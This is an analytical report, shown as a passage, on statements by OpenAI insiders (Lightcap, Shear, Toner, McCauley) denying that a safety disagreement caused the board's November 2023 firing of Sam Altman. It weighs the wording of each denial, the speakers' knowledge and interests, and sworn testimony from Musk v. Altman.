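# Statements by OpenAI insiders denying that a safety disagreement caused the 2023 firing of Sam Altman

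## The firing, the official explanation, and what "safety" could mean

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, announced that it had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He had the job back five days later. In between, the company's chief operating officer and then its new interim chief executive said that safety was not the reason. Over the next two and a half years, former directors, lawyers, witnesses under oath and Altman himself added their accounts. Some of these people flatly denied that the directors had acted over the safety of AI, while others came close to denying it. To judge any of these accounts, a reader has to know who made the decision and what reason they gave, and also has to settle the harder question of what "safety" covers.

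### The board and the five days

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter article written during the crisis, its founders had considered a government project and an ordinary startup, but they thought that no single for-profit company should control the very powerful AI they hoped to build. The work cost far more than they had planned, so in 2019 they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit to take investors' money and left the nonprofit's board in charge of both. The board's duty was to the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do) benefits all of humanity. The independent directors, who did not work for the company, held no shares in it. According to Platformer, the board could even halt the company's attempt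 to build AGI.

Six people sat on the board in November 2023. The OpenAI employees were Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The outsiders needed a fourth vote for a majority, and Sutskever joined them.

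The events ran as follows.

- Thursday, 16 November: Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner signed the decision to remove Altman, who was speaking that day at an international summit in San Francisco.
- Friday, 17 November: Altman joined a video call at noon with every director except Brockman, and Sutskever told him he was out. That is Brockman's version, which O'Brien (2023), in *OpenAI’s ex-chairman accuses board of going rogue in firing Altman*, relayed for the Associated Press. Brockman learned shortly afterwards that he had lost his own board seat, and he resigned from the company the same day. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.
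- Saturday, 18 November: The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, wrote to staff about the reasons for the removal. Negotiations over Altman's return took up the weekend.
- Sunday, 19 November: The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. As Axios' *OpenAI board names a new interim CEO* noted, he was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. The four directors sent staff a memo defending their decision.
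- Monday, 20 November: Word came that Altman and Brockman would run a new research unit at Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Sutskever apologized and said he wanted both men back. By mid-afternoon more than 95 percent of employees had signed a letter threatening to quit.
- Wednesday, 22 November: Altman returned as chief executive.

### What the board wrote

The board gave two short explanations that week. In OpenAI's (2023) post of 17 November, the directors wrote that a "deliberative review process" had found Altman "not consistently candid in his communications with the board." They said this had hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities and that they no longer had confidence in him. They also restated the company's mission and their commitment to it. They gave no example of what he had concealed or misstated, and the company declined to answer when reporters asked. The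 post uses the word "safety" twice, both times in a list of the departments that Murati ran.

All four directors signed the memo of 19 November. Deccan Herald's *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* (2023), a reprint of a New York Times report, quotes several passages from the memo. The directors told staff that removing Altman was the "only path to advance and defend the mission of OpenAI." They said that he had lost their trust, and that his behavior and "lack of transparency" had undermined their ability to supervise the company as their mandate required. Again they cited no incident, and none of the quoted passages mentions safety.

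The board's complaint about Altman's candor doesn't rule out safety as a reason for the firing. Candor means being truthful and complete with the board, and the directors didn't say what Altman had failed to be candid about. It could have been money, staff, or a product review. Platformer pointed out that Altman was reportedly seeking billions of dollars at the time for a separate company that would make AI chips, though it only raised the question of what he had told the directors about it and when. If he had kept the details from them, their complaint would have been about honesty, a conflict of interest, and, since more chips could mean faster AI development, the speed of AI, all at once.

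The directors' references to the mission are also ambiguous. OpenAI's purpose is to bring about AGI that benefits everyone, so "defending the mission" might mean slowing down or keeping the board's authority intact, and the directors did not say which. Sutskever told a staff meeting just after the removal that it had been necessary "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity." Some employees took him to mean that the company was moving too fast, though he had not said so.

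### Four things "it was about safety" could mean

Somebody who claimed in November 2023 that the removal was about safety could have had any of the following in mind.

In the rest of this report, "safety disagreement" means only a dispute between Altman and the directors over how much risk to accept, how fast to develop the technology, or whether to release a particular system. OpenAI's product releases could have caused such a dispute. At a developer conference less than two weeks before Altman's removal, the company announced GPTs, custom chatbots that Platformer described as a first step toward agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Their release reportedly infuriated Sutskever. According to The Atlantic, OpenAI had released ChatGPT a year earlier partly because it feared that its rival Anthropic was about to launch a chatbot.

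"Safety" could refer to **a fault in a product**, meaning that a model had done harm or that tests had shown it could. The directors might have held Altman responsible for one bad system even if they agreed with him about risk in general and about how fast to move. On the day of the announcement, Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, speculated from outside the company that the problem was with the individual and not the technology.

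**False or missing information about safety processes.** A safety process is a formal internal step, such as a pre-release review, meant to check a model for risks. One example was the deployment safety board (DSB), a joint OpenAI and Microsoft body that reviewed new models before release. If a chief executive told his directors that a model had passed such a review when it hadn't, or failed to tell them that it had skipped the review, they would have a complaint about his candor on a matter of safety.

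**Fear of powerful AI under a chief executive whom nobody can check.** The directors may think today's models harmless and the release schedule sensible, but worry about the future of a company that is trying to build AGI under someone whose reports to his own board they can't rely on. The sentence in the 19 November memo about the ability to supervise fits this reading well, but the board of any kind of company could have written it, so it is weak evidence by itself.

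These reasons don't exclude one another, and four people who vote the same way need not share one. But a person can hold one without holding another. Suppose a director said, "I was glad to see the model released, and I voted him out because he told us it had passed a safety review that never took place." This director could truthfully deny that there was a disagreement over safety, but would have to admit that safety had something to do with the vote. A colleague who then announced that the removal "was not over a safety disagreement" would be telling the truth, but many readers would wrongly conclude that safety played no part.

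Because those two things differ, the scope of a denial matters, meaning exactly which causes it rules out rather than which causes readers assume it rules out.

One could fairly object that a board that can't trust its chief executive will dismiss him whatever he lied about, so classifying a false statement about a review under "safety" only confuses a simple story about honesty. That would be right if the subject of the lies made no difference to the directors. If they would also have fired Altman for misleading them just as often and as seriously about office leases, safety was incidental. Otherwise, it was part of the cause, even though nobody involved had argued about how much risk to take. The directors themselves may not be certain which is true, but a board whose whole purpose is to oversee the development of AGI has more reason than most to treat lies about safety differently from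 lies about leases.

### Musk v. Altman

Most of the sworn evidence about the removal exists because of a lawsuit that Elon Musk filed in 2024 over something else. Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million in its early years, and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023. He claimed that OpenAI, Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust created by his donations and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* describes Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers's refusal in January 2026 to throw out the charitable-trust claim. A batch of depositions (pretrial questioning under oath) became public the same month. The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026, and more than 20 witnesses testified live. The events of November 2023 came up because Altman's honesty was a large part of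 Musk's case. KTVU's *Live updates* from the courtroom show Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, cross-examining Altman about what Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had said of him. On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find for OpenAI.

The jury found that Musk had sued too late. Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging* explains that his claims for breach of trust and unjust enrichment fell outside the legal time limit, and that the claim against Microsoft for aiding the breach failed because it depended on them. The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose or why four directors had dismissed Altman as chief executive, and they made no finding on whether he had been honest with the board. The American Bazaar lists a separate cut-off date for each count, and the latest, 5 August 2022, is more than fifteen months before the board acted. Even a verdict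 for Musk on the merits would not have settled the reason for the removal, because the claims concerned a trust and who profited from it.

The jury was only advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its verdict, but she adopted it immediately, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, so the case may not be over. Despite its headline, The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026) reports a promise to appeal, not a filing. The trial covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims, and Molo expected to ask the judge for permission to appeal before she dealt with the others. Swift's *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims* (2026) reports that both sides were already turning to a possible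 second phase on competition law. None of these proceedings would ask a jury to decide why Altman was removed, though they could produce more testimony about it.

### Four questions for every statement

The statements in the following sections range from a staff memo written within a day of the announcement to trial testimony from 2026. The same four questions apply to each.

The statement's exact wording determines what it rules out. "Not a safety disagreement" leaves open the other three meanings, while "nothing to do with safety" would exclude them all. A qualifier such as "specific" can narrow a denial considerably.

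Only four directors made the decision to fire Altman, so few insiders knew the reasons firsthand. Brockman chaired the board but was not on the call in which it fired Altman, and Microsoft, which had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, learned of the firing one minute before the public did. An executive who gave staff a reason that weekend had either heard it from one of the four directors or Altman, or inferred it. Even a director could speak with authority only about their own vote.

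How much weight a statement deserves depends partly on what the speaker stood to gain or lose. Investors valued OpenAI at as much as $90 billion, and within three days of the firing nearly all its employees were threatening to leave. Anyone trying to hold the company together had reason to assure customers and staff that nothing was wrong with its products, whether or not that was true. A statement the speaker would have made either way is almost no evidence, so statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more attention. The former directors had interests too, since much of the technology industry blamed them for nearly destroying the company. Every witness also had interests in a trial where one side was trying to show that Altman lies.

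Readers can compare early claims with sworn ones from the later depositions and trial. Witnesses risk more by lying under oath, but they can still misremember. These witnesses were recalling events from about two years earlier or more, and they were answering lawyers who were trying to win or defeat a claim about a charitable trust.

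## The chief operating officer's memo of 18 November 2023

The earliest denial came less than a day after the board announced Altman's removal. On the morning of Saturday, 18 November, Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, sent staff a memo about the reasons for it. Lightcap had joined when OpenAI was a small research lab, and Open Magazine's *Meet Brad Lightcap* (2026) credits him with helping to build its business and operations over eight years.

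Axios' *No "malfeasance" behind Sam Altman's firing, OpenAI memo says* printed the memo in full, and Tong's Reuters report, *OpenAI CEO's ouster was over "breakdown of communications," not "malfeasance"*, quoted the same key sentences. Lightcap told staff that the announcement "took us all by surprise" and that the leadership had since had "multiple conversations with the board" to understand its reasons. Those talks were still going on. He wrote that the leadership could nevertheless "say definitively" that neither malfeasance nor "anything related to our financial, business, safety, or security/privacy practices" was the reason. He described what had happened as "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board." He added that the company's position was "extremely strong," that Microsoft remained committed, and that Murati, the interim chief executive, had the leadership's full support.

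### What he denied

In Lightcap's sentence, "financial," "business," "safety" and "security/privacy" all describe OpenAI's "practices." On that reading, he was telling staff that the directors hadn't found anything wrong with how the company operated, such as accounting fraud, a leak of customers' data or the release of a dangerous product.

Lightcap's sentence rules out a fault in a product, but it doesn't clearly rule out a safety disagreement. Suppose Altman had wanted to release a model in December and the directors had wanted to wait six months, but everybody agreed that the company's testing was excellent. The sentence could still have been true, because nobody would have been complaining about OpenAI's safety practices. A director who feared building AGI under a chief executive the board couldn't supervise might also have agreed with the sentence, and might even have called the problem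 a breakdown in communication, though that would understate it.

The words "anything related to" count against this narrower reading. A decision about whether to release a model is surely related to a company's safety practices, and so is a false statement about whether the model passed a review. If Lightcap meant the words literally, he ruled out almost every connection with safety. The narrower reading still seems better because "safety" appears in a list with malfeasance, finances, security and privacy. A customer's lawyers would ask about these things if a supplier's chief executive left suddenly, and in that context "safety" most naturally means whether the product is safe to use. But the sentence is loosely worded, and Lightcap may not have had the distinction in mind.

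Many readers took Lightcap to mean that safety had nothing to do with the removal. At an AI company, "safety" can refer to product safety, but it is also the usual name for concerns about building dangerous systems or building them too fast. Some employees already suspected a fight over speed because of what Sutskever had told them about AGI that benefits humanity, so a denial containing the words "definitively" and "safety" seemed to address their suspicion. When Shear posted his own denial the following evening, Platformer reported that he had "also" ruled out a safety explanation, implying that Lightcap had already done so. The article said that the two statements all but exonerated Altman, and that an unspecified miscommunication did not make sense as a reason for driving him out.

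### What he could have known

Lightcap had no vote on the removal and said it had surprised him, so he had learned whatever he knew about the directors' reasons between Friday noon and Saturday morning.

Lightcap was not quite right that the news surprised "us all." The directors told Murati on Thursday night, according to GeekWire's review of more than 200 documents from the Musk litigation. She had also supplied most of the screenshots in a 52-page document about Altman that Sutskever wrote at the independent directors' request. It is unclear whether she had told Lightcap any of this by the time he wrote the memo.

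Lightcap had probably not seen that document. Sutskever testified about it on 1 October 2025 (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*). He sent it to the three independent directors using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak. He said he showed it to nobody else at OpenAI beforehand, except possibly Murati. In one section he accused Altman of lying to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about the deployment safety board.

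Lightcap was an indirect source for the document. Sutskever had written that Y Combinator, the startup incubator Altman once ran, pushed Altman out for similar behavior. He based this on something Murati said she had heard from Lightcap, but never checked it with Lightcap.

There is good evidence that the directors told the executives little, even in conversation. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reproduces the employees' letter of 20 November, whose signatories wrote that the directors had "never provided any written evidence" despite the leadership's "many requests for specific facts." Lightcap was among those threatening to leave, according to Reuters' *OpenAI staff threaten to quit unless board resigns* (2023). *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives gave the directors 30 minutes to explain the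 firing or resign, and said the executive team would quit otherwise. The executives would not have needed to demand an explanation if they already had a full one.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified at the 2026 trial that he too "never got clarity" about Altman's alleged lack of candor, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*.

The directors may have told Lightcap only what the cause wasn't. This is conjecture, but it would explain why he was so firm about that and so vague about what the cause was. On Friday afternoon, any sensible executive would have asked the directors whether there was a fraud, a data breach or a dangerous product to deal with. If none of those was their reason, they could have said no without explaining further. That answer would have given Lightcap honest grounds for the narrow denial. It would not have entitled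 him to rule out Altman's statements about safety reviews as a cause, because to do that he needed details that the directors were keeping to themselves.

### What he was trying to hold together

Jakub Pachocki, the head of research, and a few other researchers had left the company after Brockman by Friday night. Lightcap told staff that their responsibility was to "teammates, partners, users, customers, and the broader world." His work that weekend would have been much harder if any of those people had come to think the board had found something unsafe in OpenAI's products.

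Employees also stood to lose a lot of money. OpenAI was trying to arrange a sale of up to $1 billion of their stock at a company valuation of $86 billion, and the Financial Times reported that the departures had put the sale in doubt. By Monday, Jones (2023) was calling the deal "effectively dead on arrival" in *Satya Nadella added $63 billion in market value for Microsoft*. One anonymous employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip*.

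Lightcap's colleagues also wanted Altman back. On Saturday night Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI was "optimistic" that Altman and Brockman would return. By Sunday Murati was among the executives pushing the directors to reinstate them, according to the timeline that Fortune (2023) kept that weekend. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023) quotes a later statement by an OpenAI spokesperson that the senior leadership had unanimously asked for Altman's return and the board's resignation.

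Lightcap's explanation suited that campaign, because a chief executive dismissed over a breakdown in communication would be easier to bring back than one dismissed over a dangerous product. His other assurances that morning didn't last long either. Within two days, the leadership had stopped backing Murati as Altman's replacement, and most of the staff were threatening to leave the company, whose position Lightcap had called "extremely strong".

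A text exchange between Lightcap, Altman and Nadella, an exhibit in *Musk v. Altman*, shows how much money employees had at stake. They were discussing the cost of moving OpenAI's workforce to Microsoft, and Lightcap wrote that paying employees for their equity would take $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's vested shares, as Heath recounts in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. Nadella had offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any other interested employees, according to Hemmadi (2026) in *Sutskever had US$4B stake in OpenAI during board coup*. The employees' equity consisted of rights to a portion of the company's future profits rather than ordinary shares, as Siegler points out in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*. Nadella confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft had put the cost at roughly $25 billion.

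This exhibit is good evidence of which side Lightcap was on by the time he sent the texts. He was still OpenAI's chief operating officer, but he was working out with its dismissed chief executive and its largest investor how much it would cost to take the staff elsewhere.

The text exchange is weaker evidence about his motives when he wrote the memo. Siegler relays a report from The Information that Microsoft's chief technology officer publicly offered to match OpenAI employees' pay the day after the exchange, and that the board rehired Altman that night. That places the texts on about 20 November, two days after the memo. On the morning of Saturday 18 November, there was no such plan to put a price on. Nadella texted Altman at 7:42 that he had "one idea," and Microsoft's lawyers had papers for a new subsidiary ready by the evening.

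But the timing doesn't remove the motive, and may strengthen it. On Saturday morning nobody had yet promised to compensate the staff, so the value of their stakes depended on OpenAI surviving. Lightcap presumably had a stake too.

Lightcap may have been sincere. But if the directors had acted partly because Altman had misled them about a safety review, and Lightcap didn't know this, he would have had the same reasons to reassure people and would probably have sent much the same memo. The memo is therefore weak evidence that safety played no part.

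### The directors' silence

The strongest reason to believe Lightcap is that he had just spoken to the people who made the decision. They were still talking to the leadership as he wrote, and he must have known that a memo to about 770 employees could leak. If he had invented something, any of the four directors could have exposed him with one post. He also wrote "definitively" when he could have said only that he knew of no safety problem, and a careful executive would hardly use that word unless a director had told him something definite.

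The directors had reason to correct the chief operating officer if he was wrong, because his memo made it look as though they had fired a popular chief executive over very little. A safety reason might also have won them sympathy from employees who cared about the mission.

None of the four directors appears to have publicly corrected or endorsed the memo. In the passages of their own Sunday memo to staff that became public, they did not dispute Lightcap's list of exclusions, but they did not adopt his explanation either. He described a breakdown in communication, which need not be either side's fault, whereas the directors blamed Altman's behavior and lack of transparency.

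The directors held to this in the negotiations over Altman's return. According to Bloomberg's sources, he wanted a statement from the board absolving him of wrongdoing, and the directors refused. He also offered to apologize publicly for misrepresenting some directors' views while lobbying for another director's removal. One person said the board worried that this apology would make a single incident sound like the only reason for the firing, when the directors thought the problems went deeper. It's hard to believe they would have accepted poor communication without malfeasance as a fair summary of the reasons.

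Still, the directors' failure to correct Lightcap would be stronger evidence if they had usually corrected people. They told the public and the executives very little, and were still declining to explain themselves in December, so they might well have left an overbroad memo alone as part of the same policy. If they had known of a dangerous fault in ChatGPT, they would presumably have spoken up when the chief operating officer told everyone there wasn't one, so their silence does support him on that point. But it does little to show that Altman's candor about safety processes was irrelevant to the firing.

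Toner and McCauley later gave reasons that are hard to reconcile with the broad reading of the memo. Toner said publicly in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes and had not told it that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund (*Helen Toner explains why Sam Altman was fired*). In the deposition excerpts Heath published, McCauley agreed that Altman's misstatements about safety reviews were among the factors in the decision to fire him.

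If they are right, Lightcap's denial is true only if "practices" covers how OpenAI ran its reviews and finances but not what Altman told the board about them. The words can be read that way, but a reader who took "anything related to" safety practices at face value would have formed a false belief about why the directors acted.

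## Emmett Shear's statement on becoming interim chief executive

By his own account, Emmett Shear had more information than Lightcap. At 1:01 a.m. Pacific time on Monday, 20 November, he introduced himself on X as OpenAI's interim chief executive, less than four hours after The Verge (2023) reported his appointment. In a postscript, he wrote that he had "checked on the reasoning behind the change" before he took the job. He wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety" and that "their reasoning was completely different from that." He added that he wasn't "crazy enough to take this job without board support for commercializing our awesome models."

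He didn't say what the reasoning was, and people immediately asked him in the replies.

In the rest of the post, Shear said he had accepted the job after consulting his family and thinking about it for "just a few hours." He praised Altman and the staff and said that the partnership with Microsoft remained strong. He also criticized the board that had just hired him, writing that the "process and communications" around the removal had gone very badly and had damaged trust. In his first 30 days, he planned to hire an independent investigator to write a full report on the events leading up to this point, interview employees, partners, investors and customers, and rebuild the management team. Depending on what he learned, he might push for "significant governance changes."

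Shear's sentence about commercializing the models matters more than its joking tone suggests. If the directors had removed Altman for selling products too fast, they could hardly have promised his successor that they supported selling them without misleading him on the night they hired him. But OpenAI could keep selling its existing models while slowing down work on more powerful ones. Shear presumably thought so, since Axios noted that he had vocally supported a "slowdown" of work on advanced AI. His sentence is decent evidence against a fight over ChatGPT or GPTs, but much weaker evidence about how fast the directors wanted OpenAI to approach AGI.

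### The argument over "specific"

Some readers soon focused on Shear's denial of a *specific* disagreement about safety. They argued that if safety had nothing to do with the removal, he would have said so. They concluded that there must have been a general disagreement, or some other connection with safety that he couldn't honestly deny.

This argument relies on a rule of conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice described in the 1960s. Listeners expect a cooperative speaker to give as much information as the occasion calls for, and they draw conclusions when the speaker gives less. Suppose a visitor to an exhibition tells the painter, "I liked some of them." The painter will assume that the visitor didn't like them all, because otherwise he would have said so. Grice called this kind of unspoken message an implicature. The visitor hasn't said that he disliked any, and he could add "in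 fact, I liked them all" without contradicting himself.

"No disagreement on safety" rules out more than "no specific disagreement on safety." The broader claim would have been a word shorter, and the public badly wanted to know whether it was true. Shear still made the narrower claim, so by this reasoning he must not have been in a position to make the broader one.

That follows only if Shear was choosing his words carefully, and even then it doesn't show that the broader claim was false. He had been looking into the matter for less than a day and may not have known whether that claim was true. Not knowing would explain his qualifier at least as well as keeping a secret would.

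Shear was also probably not choosing his words with care. He was writing at one in the morning after a day of calls, and the post contains slips such as "Depending on the results everything we learn from these." Grice's rule is much more useful for a statement that lawyers have reviewed. Shear did put asterisks around "not," so he gave this sentence at least some thought. But the asterisks make the denial more emphatic, which would be odd if he were quietly trying to limit it.

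The opposing view is that "specific" adds nothing to the meaning here, as often happens after a negative in ordinary speech. Somebody who says "I wasn't calling about anything specific" isn't hinting at a vague reason for the call. Shear also went on to say that the reasoning was "completely different," which on this view settles the matter.

Alternatively, the word may have come from the directors. Axios' *What OpenAI's board was thinking* (2023) cited a person familiar with their thinking, who said that no single incident had led to the removal, only a growing sense that they couldn't trust Altman to be fully candid. Bloomberg (2023) reported in December that the directors were similarly worried during the negotiations that people would mistake one incident for the whole reason. If they told Shear on Sunday that there had been no specific incident, he could have used the word in his post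 without meaning to hedge. This is a guess, but it fits what people close to the board were telling reporters.

Shear wrote that the reasoning was "completely different from that," meaning from a disagreement on safety. A director who had voted Altman out for misreporting a safety review could sincerely have said the same, so the phrase doesn't rule out every reason connected to safety. But it is strong evidence that Shear wasn't using the word "specific" to conceal a general disagreement. If the four directors had voted as they did because they thought Altman was too reckless with powerful AI, no honest person would have called that completely different from a disagreement about safety.

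Shear denied that a safety disagreement of any kind caused the firing, and probably also denied that a product fault did. He did not rule out false information about safety processes, or fear of powerful AI under a chief executive whom nobody could check. The person who spoke to Axios gave a reason very close to that fear, saying that the board saw its primary job as safely developing ever more capable technology and felt it couldn't do that job if it couldn't trust what Altman told it. Shear could have heard this explanation on Sunday and still posted his denial honestly.

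News reports quickly broadened what he had denied. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that he had dismissed speculation about "a spat over the safety of powerful AI models," which omits the word "specific" but still refers to a dispute. By Tuesday, Bloomberg's *Sam Altman, OpenAI Board Open Talks to Negotiate His Possible Return* (2023) was reporting that "board members and staffers" had called the removal unrelated to "malfeasance" or "safety," but it didn't name any board member who had said this. Lightcap had denied a problem with safety practices and Shear had denied a disagreement on safety, but anyone who read only Bloomberg's sentence would have thought that insiders had ruled out safety altogether.

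### A few hours on a Sunday

Shear took no part in the decision to remove Altman, so he learned the reasons from other people. He said that the board "shared the situation" with him and asked him to take the job, and that he spent the rest of the day talking to the directors, a few major partners and some employees. When he said he "checked on the reasoning", he therefore probably meant that he asked the directors and believed their answer.

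The directors were in a hurry to fill the post. In *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Field quotes messages Murati and Altman exchanged that night, which became public through *Musk v. Altman*. Murati told Altman that the directors wanted "a new ceo in place tonight" and described Shear as "rando twitch guy."

Murati's messages also show that the directors were willing to give reasons in conversation. She told Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons and the issues with you." If they did that for Murati, who was helping Altman return, they presumably did something similar for Shear, whom they were trying to hire. In the same exchange, she told Altman that the directors didn't care if everyone quit and just didn't want his "hand on agi." This is Murati's paraphrase, and she was hardly neutral by then. But if the directors said anything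 like it to Shear, he heard a reason that concerned AGI as well as trust, and did not count it as a disagreement on safety.

Press reports soon cast doubt on how much the board had told Shear about its reasons. The Verge (2023) reported on Monday that he had so far been unable to get the board's detailed reasoning in writing. On Tuesday Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter who said that even Shear had been "left in the dark." He had reportedly told people close to OpenAI that he didn't plan to stay unless the board clearly explained its reasons to him in writing.

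Taken literally, this contradicts Shear's post, because he couldn't have known that the directors' reasoning was completely different from a safety dispute if he knew nothing about it. The sources were anonymous, and some of them may have wanted Altman back, in which case it would have suited them for the board to appear unable to justify itself even to its own chief executive. But both outlets report that Shear asked for a written explanation, which suggests a way to reconcile the reports with the post. Someone who had heard no explanation would ask for one in any form, so his request for a written one suggests that he had heard something and wanted either details he could check or a version the directors couldn't later change.

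The directors had Sutskever's 52-page document about Altman, which was weeks old and included the accusation about the deployment safety board. If The Verge was right, Shear had not received that document or anything like it by Monday, so he probably wrote his denial without having read the accusation. The directors may have had legal reasons for not putting things in writing. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) quoted a person at a venture fund invested in OpenAI, who warned that legal action "could come as soon as tomorrow."

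Shear seems not to have considered his Sunday inquiries conclusive, since he promised an independent investigation in the same post in which he reported them. He might have wanted the investigation mainly for the employees' benefit, but he asked for a report on the "entire process," and a careful man would have waited for that report before describing the board's reasoning so firmly.

Still, the directors had little reason to hide a safety disagreement from Shear. Henshall (2023) pointed out in *Who Is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's New CEO?* that he had spoken publicly, more than once, about the existential risks (threats to humanity's survival) he believed advanced AI could pose. If the directors had removed Altman for taking such risks too lightly, saying so would have helped them recruit Shear. Instead, he came away believing they had acted for a completely different reason. This is the best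 evidence his post offers against a safety disagreement, but it isn't conclusive, because he also wanted assurances about selling the models, and directors who needed a chief executive by the end of the night might have played down any doubts about speed.

The board's choice of Shear is weak evidence that a safety disagreement did cause the firing. He was known for wanting to slow AI down, so hiring him suggests that the board cared about the risks of AI when it looked for a successor, but it doesn't show that those risks were why it had dismissed Altman.

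### Who needed to hear it

OpenAI's staff was already in revolt when Shear posted his statement. Employees had refused to attend a meeting with him on Sunday, and The Verge reported that they responded on Slack to the news of his appointment with a "fuck you" emoji. The letter threatening mass resignation came out later on Monday, so Shear couldn't have been answering it, but he almost certainly knew how angry employees were.

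Microsoft was also a problem, because Altman had decided on Sunday evening to go there. Nadella publicly welcomed Shear, but Fortune (2023) reported that Nadella was also hinting that Altman might return to OpenAI. He wanted "Sam and Greg to have a fantastic home" if they didn't go back. The investors Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global were pressing for Altman's reinstatement, and Sequoia Capital was working with them, according to Bloomberg.

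All these people had a stake in OpenAI's products, and they might expect a board that had dismissed its chief executive over safety to hold those products back. Shear had called for a slowdown and the same directors had chosen him, so anxious employees must have seen him as someone sent to shut the company down. He needed to dispel that suspicion whether or not it was right about the directors' motives, which must be why he followed the denial immediately with a promise about commercializing the models.

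Shear had no settlement to protect when he posted at 1 a.m., because the directors had largely refused to deal with Altman until Monday. By Tuesday, however, he was speaking for D'Angelo and the board in talks over Altman's return, while Brian Chesky, the chief executive of Airbnb, spoke for Altman. That role would have given Shear good reason to leave the denial alone, even if he had since learned something that complicated it. His failure to correct the post that week is therefore weak evidence that it was complete.

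Shear had some reasons to be careful about what he said. He had promised a full report, which might have contradicted him within weeks. People who shared his worries about AI would not easily have forgiven him for covering up a dispute over safety. Nobody had forced him to mention the subject, and he could have said he would wait for the investigator. He also openly criticized the board, which makes it hard to believe he was just speaking for it.

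Shear was probably sincere, which is some evidence that a safety disagreement didn't cause the firing. If the directors had told him they thought Altman was moving too fast, he would more likely have kept quiet about their reasons than volunteered a false denial. But as with Lightcap's memo, sincerity doesn't rule out that false statements about safety reviews contributed to the firing, because the directors may have given Shear only a general complaint about trust.

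### His later remarks

Shear stepped aside about 72 hours after taking the job. On Tuesday night he wrote that he was "deeply pleased" with the agreement to bring Altman back (Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement*). He wrote that he hadn't known at first what the right path would be, but that this one "maximized safety alongside doing right by all stakeholders involved."

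Shear was comparing Altman's return with the alternatives. One was that most of the staff would follow Altman to Microsoft, where OpenAI's nonprofit board would have had no authority over their work. Someone who thought Altman needed close supervision could have preferred to have him back at OpenAI for that reason, so the comparison does not show that Shear thought Altman posed no danger.

In a later interview, Shear described four camps in the debate over AI, distinguished by whether people want to slow the technology down or speed it up, and by whether they expect its effects to be moderate or world-shattering. The interviewer asked whether Altman and the board had simply belonged to different camps. Shear referred to his post on X and said he didn't think there was any "significant difference between what Sam believes and what the board believes" about timelines or danger. He thought the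 dispute "had nothing to do with that." He said he couldn't see into anyone's brain but "saw no evidence that that was the case."

Shear stood by his denial in the interview, this time without the word "specific". He denied any significant difference of belief, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that he had chosen that word in 2023 to conceal a general dispute about AI risk. The interview deserves more weight than the post on this point, because he no longer had to calm OpenAI's staff and was drawing on three days of dealing with the directors instead of a few hours. But he was less certain than in the post, where he had described the board's reasoning as a fact he had checked. In the interview he offered a personal opinion and said he had seen no evidence against it.

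His claim that Altman and the directors believed much the same things may be too generous, since the release of GPTs reportedly infuriated Sutskever. Even if the claim is right, it concerns beliefs about AI, not decisions. Two people can agree that AGI is ten years away and might be catastrophic, and still disagree sharply over whether to release a particular model this month. The interviewer had asked about rival camps, and his answer did not address whether Altman had told the directors the truth about safety reviews, which shared beliefs would not guarantee.

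## What Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley said in public, 2023 and 2024

Helen Toner was one of the four directors who voted to fire Altman, whereas Lightcap and Shear could only pass on or interpret what the directors had told them. On the evening of 29 November 2023, a week after Altman got his job back, she resigned from the board in five posts on X. Toner (2023) wrote that the decision to fire Altman "was about the board's ability to effectively supervise the company." She acknowledged that there had been speculation, but wrote that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work."

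The speculation was mostly about a disagreement over how quickly to commercialize AI. Fortune (2023) had reported a belief that Sutskever was the board's ringleader and had exploited this disagreement. It also reported a claim by Bloomberg's anonymous sources that his differences with Altman had come to a head at the developer conference.

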